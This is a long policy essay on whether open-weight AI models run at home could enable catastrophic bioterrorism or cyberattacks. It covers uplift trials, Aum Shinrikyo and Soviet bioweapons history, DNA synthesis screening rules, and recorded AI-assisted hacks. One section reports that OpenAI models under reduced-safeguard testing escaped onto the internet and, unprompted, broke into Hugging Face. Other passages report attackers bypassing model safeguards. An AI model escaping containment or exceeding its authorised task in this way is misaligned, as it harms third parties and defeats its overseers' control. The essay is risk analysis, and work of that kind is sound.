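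In the Zhang study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Removing the safeguards would therefore have made little difference for questions like these in mid-2025. The questions were about legitimate laboratory skills that could be misused, so we can't infer from this how the models would have treated openly malicious requests. Companies have also changed their safeguards since.

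Open-weight models have now outscored those closed models on at least one written test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on the human pathogen test. In the Zhang study, the closed models averaged 41% alone, and novices using them also scored 41%. The two studies may have used different versions of the test, so the comparison is approximate. The 13 models include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which an expensive workstation can run. Beam has 501 billion parameters, which would take up about 250 GB at 4 bits each, far more than a gaming card can hold.

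If models on home computers are about a year behind the frontier, by late 2026 they should roughly match the models in the Active Site trial or do somewhat better. The trial could then give a first estimate of how much a local model would help a novice today. The benefit would probably be modest, with a large one unlikely but not excluded. This estimate could be too high, because small models store fewer specialized facts and the trial's participants could switch between several of the world's best models. It could also be too low, because people have had more practice with AI since then and newer models may give better advice.

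Reflection AI judges that Beam does not materially expand the threat beyond that from comparable open-weight models. That comparison does not measure how much more such models help a novice than the internet does.

A direct test would give novices a model that fits on a gaming card, with its refusals removed, and compare them with people using the internet alone. It would be cheap by the standards of AI development. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

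Timing is a bigger difficulty for open weights. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on faster tests in between. If a trial then revealed a danger, the company could strengthen a closed model's safeguards. He points out that this doesn't work for irreversible releases. A trial of an open-weight model would have to come before its release, and Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

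## What past bioweapons efforts show about obstacles outside the computer

The Active Site trial gave novices an equipped laboratory, supplies and a clear goal. Someone making a biological weapon would have to arrange all of that in secret, alone or with a few accomplices. Past weapons efforts are the most direct evidence of how hard this is. They suggest that a lack of published information was seldom the main problem, since even groups with money and educated members failed. But there are very few cases, and none of these groups had an adviser that could answer technical questions at any hour.

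### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in the 1980s, ran the largest known biological weapons effort outside a government. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers were key to averting a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries.

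Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the study. It drew on interviews and correspondence with former cult leaders, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had been more interested in the cult's chemical weapons, which had killed people. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the study in its early stages, summarizes its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

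Asahara turned to biological weapons around 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. That year it released large amounts of what it hoped was a deadly toxin, and the authorities did not notice. In 1992 it began work on a different agent, and in 1993 it tried again with both. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people appear to have been harmed. The cult's mass-casualty attacks used the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

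The cult's biological effort had millions of dollars, its own production facilities and about a dozen inner-circle members willing to commit crimes. The man in charge had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Bleek thinks the cult most probably never had a harmful form of either agent. He adds that it would probably have failed even with one, because it was also bad at producing and spreading agents and at protecting its own members.

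A competent adviser might have pointed out some of these mistakes, but the cult also ignored information it already had. Although animals exposed to one product showed no ill effects, and neither did members exposed by accident, the cult still went ahead with the releases. Its leaders were also interested in earthquake machines and space mirrors several miles wide. Better advice would have helped only if someone in the group had asked sensible questions and Asahara had listened.

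Fear of detection also hampered the cult's work, more than detection itself did. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers of organisms because investigators might trace a purchase. When police arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. Police collected samples in 1993 after neighbours complained about a foul smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

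Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. But Bleek attributes the cult's failure as much to its bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had resources that no cult could match. Its biological weapons programme ran from the 1920s to the early 1990s, employed tens of thousands of people at its height and had its own research institutes and factories. It produced dangerous material in quantity, and in 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people.

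Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, nevertheless regards the programme as a poor return on an enormous investment. Her article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) concludes from the Soviet and American programmes that gathering the necessary information and experts does not guarantee success, which also depends on how managers organize the work and whether people pass on what they learn. In her 2014 book of the same name, the chapter on the Soviet Union is subtitled "failed integration" and the chapter on the United States "scientific progress, operational failure".

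Weapons work goes through several stages, and people at one stage need to know what those at the previous one learned by trial and error. If an organization loses that knowledge, its staff have to solve old problems again before they can attempt new ones. According to a *Book review* of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work, her account could also serve as advice on running any research institute.

NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concluded that making a militarily useful weapon was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". It also depended on skills that workers had built up over years. The study was about "brain drain", the fear that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services abroad. If documents and equipment had been enough, governments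 would have had less reason to worry about where the scientists went.

The Soviet history is evidence about states that wanted large, reliable arsenals, a more demanding goal than a single attack. A small group wouldn't need to supply an army and would have fewer departments to coordinate, but it would also have far less money, time and expertise.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two US senators, in two batches about three weeks apart. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the conclusion, and some scientists still dispute it.

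If the FBI was right, one person with no organization or special budget did what Aum could not do with thousands of members. But that person had decades of professional experience, access to the organism and equipment, and a legitimate reason to use them. Because the same person had all these advantages, we can't tell from this case how much the knowledge contributed by itself. The case is also evidence against the hope that highly trained people are hardly ever willing to kill.

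The attack also shows that a biological attack can succeed and still fall far short of devastation. It killed five people and caused national alarm and a very expensive clean-up, but Bostrom's threshold is about 240 million times that death toll.

### Skill, organization and secrecy

These histories support a widely held view that information is an attacker's smallest obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley refines this view. She considers knowledge a more significant barrier than material for biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, where getting the material is the main obstacle. By knowledge, she means the kind that scientists acquire by working with one another. According to George Mason University's summary of her views (2024), AI and other new tools do not remove this barrier, because they create new problems that require their own expertise.

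Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes some of this skill as muscle memory and sense memory, which people gain from hands-on mentorship and cannot get from reading the whole internet. Living things also respond to handling and to their surroundings, so a plan that looks right still has to be tested. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

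Secrecy makes the other problems worse. People learn practical skills most easily from colleagues, but each colleague might talk to the police. A group can divide the work so that nobody knows too much, as Aum partly did with its rank and file, but then its members can't learn from one another's mistakes. A secret group also can't openly ask for help or hire the best candidates.

A locally run model might matter most here, because an attacker can discuss a problem with it without a company or anyone else seeing the conversation. It could therefore replace some of the advice that the attacker would otherwise have to seek from people who might report them, but not the skill of someone who has done the work before.

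### The reply

Critics think the importance of tacit knowledge, or skill that nobody can put into words, is taken on faith. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that assessments of AI wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires such knowledge. They pointed to people without formal training who had completed complex technical projects by themselves. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, takes up their argument and discusses whether AI lowers the barrier or just makes explicit knowledge easier to find.

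Some skills that earlier generations could learn only in person are now easier to acquire. Revill and Jefferson argue that communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge, though they stress that the concept is hard to define. Participants in the Active Site trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits this argument, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Future AI that uses a camera to watch someone work and comments on what they do might teach more of this skill than text or video can.

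The reanalysis of that trial by Rodriguez and colleagues also weakens the case that tacit knowledge is an obstacle. Many failures that had looked like poor manual skill began with a wrong decision at the computer, often on a model's advice. Historians could make the same error about Aum, because it is hard to tell from the outside whether a group lacked skill, made a bad choice that better advice would have prevented, or was badly run.

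In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange goes further and discusses "the end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". The interview covers an experiment in which an AI model designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Some worked in the laboratory, and the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute to biological design, but much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because experienced scientists made and tested the viruses.

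Hardly anyone claims that practical skill is irrelevant. The two sides disagree about how much of the difficulty good advice removes. The Soviet and Aum cases can't settle that, because nobody involved had such advice.

### A median of zero

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. He takes this as a sign that "most bioterrorists are very bad at their job". He adds that the list leaves out people caught before they released anything.

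Death counts understate the harm of some attacks. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The larger problem is that the median doesn't reflect the worst cases, which matter most here. If 19 attacks killed nobody and a twentieth killed a million people, the median would be zero and the average 50,000.

A short run of failures also can't rule out a small chance of success. If 20 groups each had an independent 14% chance of causing mass casualties, all 20 would still fail about one time in 20. In the earlier calculation, with about 8,200 motivated people, a chance of 1 in 2,700 each was enough to make devastation 95% likely. Ruling out a chance that small with 95% confidence would take about 8,100 failures in a row. Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological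 weapon.

The record is also a biased sample of the people who might attack. This is selection bias, and it works in several directions:

- Attacks that nobody notices drop out of the record. Aum's first releases would probably be unknown today if the cult had not gone on to use sarin. Missing failures make attackers look more successful than they are.
- Early arrests have a less certain effect. The people the police catch may be the careless ones, but some might have succeeded if left alone.
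- Capable people may have looked at the difficulty and chosen guns, explosives or chemicals. They never appear in a list of biological attacks, but they might if the work became easier.

The last bias matters most for AI. The record describes people who tried when expert help was hard to get, and many of them were unskilled or badly led. If good advice becomes common, the success rate and the kind of person who tries could change. Past failures would then be a poor guide to the future.

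Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out a bias in public discussion of AI-enabled biological weapons. The people who understand the risk best mostly work in laboratories and government agencies and do not write about it publicly, while advocacy groups have incentives to focus on the worst case. According to Second Thoughts, practitioners see these weapons as less imminent and less accessible than the public debate implies.

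### Outsourced and automated laboratories

An attacker needs less hands-on skill if someone else's laboratory or a robot does the physical work. Companies already carry out experiments for customers, and some laboratories let researchers run automated equipment remotely. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that robotics and automated laboratories will reduce the competence an attacker needs.

There is little public evidence on how large the effect is, and the published trials don't measure it because participants worked by hand. A machine can repeat a well-defined procedure more consistently than a novice, but someone still has to specify the work, interpret the result and decide what to do when the procedure fails. The LabBench results suggest that current AI agents are weak at deciding what to do after a failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that new tools demand new expertise also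 applies here, though less to tools designed for beginners.

Using somebody else's laboratory also means giving up secrecy, because the operator can ask who the customer is, what the work is for and whether the order makes sense. Outsourcing may require less skill but bring more scrutiny, if operators do check. A future private machine that needed neither skill nor an outside company would be a bigger change, and could turn a harmless open-weight model into part of a black ball.

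### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies. Before filling an order, a company can compare the sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Interest in these checks dates to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized a virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount that private companies began developing screening software a few years later and used it voluntarily.

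Screening doesn't require surveillance of private computers, because the check happens only when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. It works the same way whether the advice came from a local model, a closed one or a textbook. This makes it especially useful against misuse of open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an estimate that screening in the UK yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 it costs, and they expect a similar figure for the United States. The benefit is less certain than the modest cost, because estimating it requires guessing how likely a rare catastrophe is. Free screening software has reduced the cost further.

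Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and with little delay.

### The law in 2026

A national policy the White House issued on November 5, 2026 will require institutions that receive federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 framework the policy replaces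 relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an institution that violates the new policy can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The requirements take full effect in October 2027, but a later administration could change them because they are not in a statute.

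Extending the duty to the whole market would take an act of Congress. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, and NTI wants Congress to pass a merged version early in the session that begins in January 2027.

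The bills have unusual support from the companies they affect. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to want the same rules for their competitors.

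The UK government has screening guidance for both suppliers and users. In August 2026, ministers were considering legislation that would require companies to verify that their customers are legitimate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act on December 16, 2025. The text published by the Council of the EU describes national rules on screening as "divergent or absent". The act was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* reported that EU ministers agreed a position in June on a companion directive, which covers other matters, including genetically modified microorganisms, but that Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic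 nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares a mandatory rule with two weaker options, voluntary guidance and conditions on EU research funding.

Countries can require screening without waiting for a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if the United States required screening from everyone who sells there, foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep their American customers. She also warns about gridlock in Congress and rules that fail to keep up with technology.

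### Whether the inputs stay controllable

Synthetic DNA is widely used, like the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's "easy nukes". But DNA makers know the sequence they are producing, so unlike suppliers of those materials, they can refuse a dangerous order without restricting supply for everyone else. Rules also limit access to dangerous organisms, which are another input. As long as controls like these hold, knowledge alone does not make a black ball, even if a model on every home computer can supply it.

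In the earlier example where a model gave every motivated person the necessary knowledge, the danger ranged from slight to near certain, depending on what share of them could get past the other obstacles. Governments can't take the knowledge back once the weights are public, but they can still reduce that share by tightening controls on materials as the technology changes.

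## Recorded AI-assisted cyberattacks and what limits their damage

A hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so controls on DNA and dangerous organisms don't prevent cyberattacks. If AI is making individuals much more destructive, cyberattacks are a likely place to see it first. Since 2025, AI has made real attacks faster, cheaper and more frequent. But the costliest attacks on record caused losses thousands of times smaller than Bostrom's threshold for devastation. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly traced a damaging attack to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

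### Attacks that AI companies found on their own services

The best-documented cases involve closed models, because the companies that run them can see what attackers asked for. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, and it is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them and took private data. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

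A month before that disclosure, OpenAI (2025) had reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster but were gaining no new offensive abilities from its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, likewise found that no state-backed group had achieved a breakthrough that changed the overall threat.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a new kind of case, in which it was highly confident that an AI model, probably not Google's own Gemini, had helped criminals find a previously unknown software flaw and develop a way to exploit it. The criminals planned to attack many targets at once, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

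Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving closed Claude models. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer from an attack's sophistication whether a state or an individual carried it out.

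Even so, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. So far, greater AI autonomy has allowed attackers to hit more targets without making each attack much more destructive.

### Open-weight models in the record

The clearest example of malware using a local model is PromptLock, which turned out not to be a crime. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the program and named it, calling it the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. CyberScoop reported that PromptLock used a local copy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. At 4 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 10 GB, so it fits on a gaming graphics card.

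Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The researchers had uploaded it to a malware-scanning website without clearly marking it as academic work. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, it had no victims and did not work outside the laboratory. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind PromptLock, showed that open models could write working parts of ransomware and run a test attack without human help. PromptLock is therefore evidence of what a small local model can do, but it is not evidence that criminals use one.

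Another supposed example was Xanthorox, a hacking AI sold to criminals. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) described it as built to run on private infrastructure. Google's February report found that Xanthorox relied on commercial AI services with their safeguards bypassed, although its sellers had claimed it was an independent model.

Attacks by Chinese groups are better evidence that open-weight models are used in real attacks. In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and advanced malware. The news site OODAloop lists DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3 among the models these groups used, though TeamT5 could not always identify the model. Cybersecurity News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks*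 (2026) covers a China-linked campaign that used DeepSeek V4 Pro alongside a closed model.

However, a hacker who uses an open-weight model may not be running it locally. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also offer their models online, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is far too large for a gaming graphics card. A state can afford the servers to run Kimi K3 privately, but an attack run that way would be little evidence of what people can do at home.

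Anthropic found groups that specialized in stealing its customers' access keys, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key gives the thief free computing power and makes the activity look like the owner's. The thefts suggest that many attackers don't yet consider local models an adequate substitute for closed ones, though Anthropic wouldn't have seen attackers who do.

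### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The system reached some internal data and credentials, but the company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it hosts for the public. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it did not know whether the system was a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

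Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions to the test. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and nobody had told it to attack another company.

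The incident is relevant to open-weight models even though none carried out the attack. The AI agents caused harm without anyone from the apocalyptic residual directing them. A capable agent on a home computer could do the same if its owner gave it a difficult task and an internet connection. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon.

Home computers would still lack the computing power used in this intrusion. The agents that carried it out used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and many of them shared their discoveries across separate test runs. Once this kind of agent was small enough, someone with one graphics card could run it, but not such a large group of them.

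### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed North Korea. After an investigation, Binance described months of preparation, including a fake job interview and the misuse of one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

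Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that what was new was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". His company sells protection against this kind of deception, and the hackers may have used AI in ways that left no trace. But if Segal is right, the year's largest theft is evidence about the dangers of giving AI tools access to a company's systems, and hardly any about models on personal computers.

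Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that, according to Binance's co-chief executive, the exchange replaced 98% of the affected assets within days. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) expects the exchange to recover but warns that AI will soon intensify such attacks.

### The blind spot over local use

The public record greatly underrepresents local models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, but nobody could compile a similar list for a downloaded model. De Gregorio points out that people who run a model themselves can keep its activity from being recorded, which makes it hard to trace an attack to the model.

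Even providers of closed models see only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If someone planned an attack with a closed model and carried it out with a local one, the provider might see only the planning.

A shortage of recorded cases can't establish that local misuse is rare, because attacks with local models may be recorded less often. In a hypothetical example, attackers use closed models in 200 attacks and local models in 100. If providers notice half of the first group and investigators correctly identify the model in 1% of the second, the record will contain 100 attacks with closed models and one with a local model. Hugging Face examined more than 17,000 recorded events after it was attacked and still could not tell what kind of model was used in the attack.

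Because of the blind spot, the attacker's tool is much harder to detect than the damage. A company that loses its data or has to shut its factories usually notices, whatever model the attacker used. Total losses from cyberattacks therefore give a rough upper limit on the visible damage that local models have done so far. The limit does not cover thefts of secrets that nobody has noticed, or access that an attacker is saving for later.

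### What an attacker needs besides a way in

To cause serious damage after breaking into a computer, an attacker also has to reach something valuable and avoid detection long enough to turn access into money or lasting harm. Meanwhile, defenders can close the entry point and restore what was lost.

Valuable targets tend to have better protection. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. AI made it easy to try many targets, and the group stole other companies' access keys, but it never got the model despite trying more than a dozen approaches.

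Staying hidden is also harder in a real network than in tests like Kimi K3's, where nobody was watching for intruders. AI can help attackers avoid detection, too. The Russian espionage group used agents to rework its tools when security products began to recognize them, so each new detection protected defenders for less time.

JadePuffer, an attack from late June 2026, shows how hard it can be to make money from such attacks. According to CyberScoop, the security company Sysdig called it the first case of an AI agent managing an extortion operation from break-in to ransom note, although the agent did not do every step. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) judged the attacker unskilled because they had kept no keys to unlock the victim's files. ZeroFox found that the payment address in the ransom note was a well-known example from Bitcoin's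 documentation. The model may have copied it from its training data, or the attacker may have chosen it deliberately.

The attack destroyed data but probably earned little or nothing. An attacker who only wants destruction, as a member of the apocalyptic residual might, would not care about the money. This first attempt was also clumsy, but later ones may not be. Three weeks afterward, the same attackers returned with software designed to encrypt trained AI models, which can cost more than $500,000 each to replace, according to Sysdig.

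### Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can examine their own software and systems openly, and a software maker that fixes a flaw can protect every customer who installs the update. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Google also discovered the criminals' planned mass attack in May, which shows that defenders can sometimes act first.

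AI also helped Hugging Face respond. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and other models then reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. This supports the claim in the technology companies' July letter that defenders need capable open models.

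The argument that attackers have the advantage rests on speed and on the difficulty of defending everything. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, attackers used a single stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Many organizations take weeks to install a security update. Attackers can also choose the least prepared of a thousand organizations, and AI makes it worthwhile to attack small ones that were once not worth the effort. TeamT5's finding that attacks more than doubled fits this pattern, although damage may not have risen in proportion.

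Companies also create new weaknesses when they adopt AI, so using it for defense brings some risk. The Binance hackers misused an internal AI tool, and thieves now look for AI access keys as well as passwords.

Judging by the evidence from 2026, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders in the short run, especially when the targets have few security staff. Large technology companies may already gain more than their attackers do, because they have the best models and can fix flaws quickly. It is unclear which side will gain more in the long run, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly ordinary organizations install the fixes that AI makes possible. Even a lasting advantage for attackers would not make hacking a black ball unless the damage could grow enormously.

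### How far past attacks fall short of devastation

NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in June 2017, is usually considered the costliest cyberattack on record. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. A 2025 attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion).

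Bostrom's economic threshold is a halving of world GDP for a decade. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion a year, so this would cost about $60 trillion a year, or $600 trillion in all. The table compares this loss with those from past attacks and a hypothetical one. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated it would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, or $16 trillion in the most extreme version.

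| Event | Estimated loss | Number needed to equal one year's loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | 24,000 |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | 9,500 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 6,000 |
| Lloyd's payments scenario | $0.7 trillion a year | 86 |
| Lloyd's most extreme version | $3.2 trillion a year | 19 |

The comparison is approximate because damage and GDP measure different things. The Binance theft mostly moved wealth from one owner to another, so it probably reduced world output by much less than $6.3 billion. Other attacks may cost more than estimated if they disrupt businesses that nobody surveyed. Even if the estimate for NotPetya were ten times too low, the damage would still be hundreds of times too small, and the loss would also have to last a decade.

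Cyberattacks have fallen at least as far short of Bostrom's alternative threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths. Attacks on hospitals have delayed treatment and contributed to some deaths, but nowhere near that many.

### Many attacks at once

The best argument that hacking could reach the threshold is that the harm from many attackers adds up, as it does in "easy nukes". If each successful attacker caused as much damage as NotPetya, about 6,000 of them a year would be enough. That is 73% of the 8,200 people in the earlier estimate of the apocalyptic residual, but that estimate is probably too low for hacking. If one person in 100,000 were willing to carry out such an attack, only about 7% of those willing would have to succeed each year. An AI model that let any of these people cause as much damage as NotPetya would be extremely dangerous.

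No known model comes close to doing this. A state carried out NotPetya, and in the September cases individuals used AI to steal data from dozens of organizations, but they did not each cause billions of dollars in damage. Losses from many attacks also wouldn't simply add up, because a factory that is already shut can't lose the same day's production twice, and defenders would fix the flaws that early attacks exposed. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that governments would intervene after billions of dollars in damage, long before the internet collapsed.

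Simultaneous attacks would leave less time for repairs and intervention. Many organizations also depend on the same software, so one failure can disrupt many of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the affected systems were back online within a week, but the damage from a deliberate attack could be as widespread and harder to reverse.

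Speed of recovery matters because the fall in GDP has to last. Suppose that an organization takes time *R* to recover from an attack and then works normally for time *T* before the next one. The share of time it spends out of action is

*R* / (*R* + *T*).

To keep an organization out of action half the time, attackers have to disable it again after a working period (*T*) as long as its recovery time (*R*). After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. If ten days were typical, attackers would have to disable each organization about 180 times in a decade, each time ten days after it recovered. If recovery took a year, five attacks over the decade would be enough.

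This is why infrastructure is the most serious concern. A long power failure would stop almost everything else, so attackers would not need to hit every business. Physical damage could also take much longer to repair than software. The limited record is fairly reassuring. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the operators restored it within about six hours, partly by running equipment by hand.

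Recovery could be much slower if essential services failed at the same time. Maersk had working suppliers, telephones and electricity while it rebuilt its network. If those had failed as well, *R* might have been months, and shortages of food, water and medicine could have killed people. No past attack has caused such a combined failure, so we can't rule out a recovery this slow from the recovery times of single companies and regions.

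But even destruction on the scale of a world war may not last long enough. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's GDP halved between 1944 and 1945 but had returned to its wartime peak by about 1953. Japan had outside help that a devastated world would lack, but it also had to rebuild bombed cities. Most cyberattacks leave buildings, machines and skilled people intact.

Hacking could also contribute to devastation indirectly, for example if a government mistook a cyberattack on its military systems for the start of a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons would then cause most of the deaths, and the AI model would at most be one component of the black ball.

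## The argument that AI speeds the invention of other dangerous technologies

If AI helps researchers invent things faster, it may help them reach a black ball sooner, even if nobody misuses the AI. AI would then be a meta-technology, one whose main effect is to speed up the invention of other technologies. On this argument, dangerous inventions would come earlier, but whether the total danger would grow depends on what happens to the protections against them.

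### The three premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI speeds up invention in general.
2. Some of the inventions within reach are black balls.
3. Institutions and defences do not speed up as much as invention does.

The conclusion is that AI makes civilization more likely to meet a black ball before it is ready to survive one.

The second premise is the vulnerable world hypothesis with "within reach" added, and nobody has settled whether it is true. Bostrom's more realistic version of the urn suggests three ways AI could make matters worse. Some of the balls are linked, so a tool that helps make one discovery may also lead to others that nobody wanted. For instance, a better method of designing proteins could lead to both medicines and toxins. Many people are reaching into the urn, and AI agents that do research add to their number. The urn is also tubular, meaning that some inventions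 have to come before others, so faster progress on harmless technologies can bring dangerous ones within reach.

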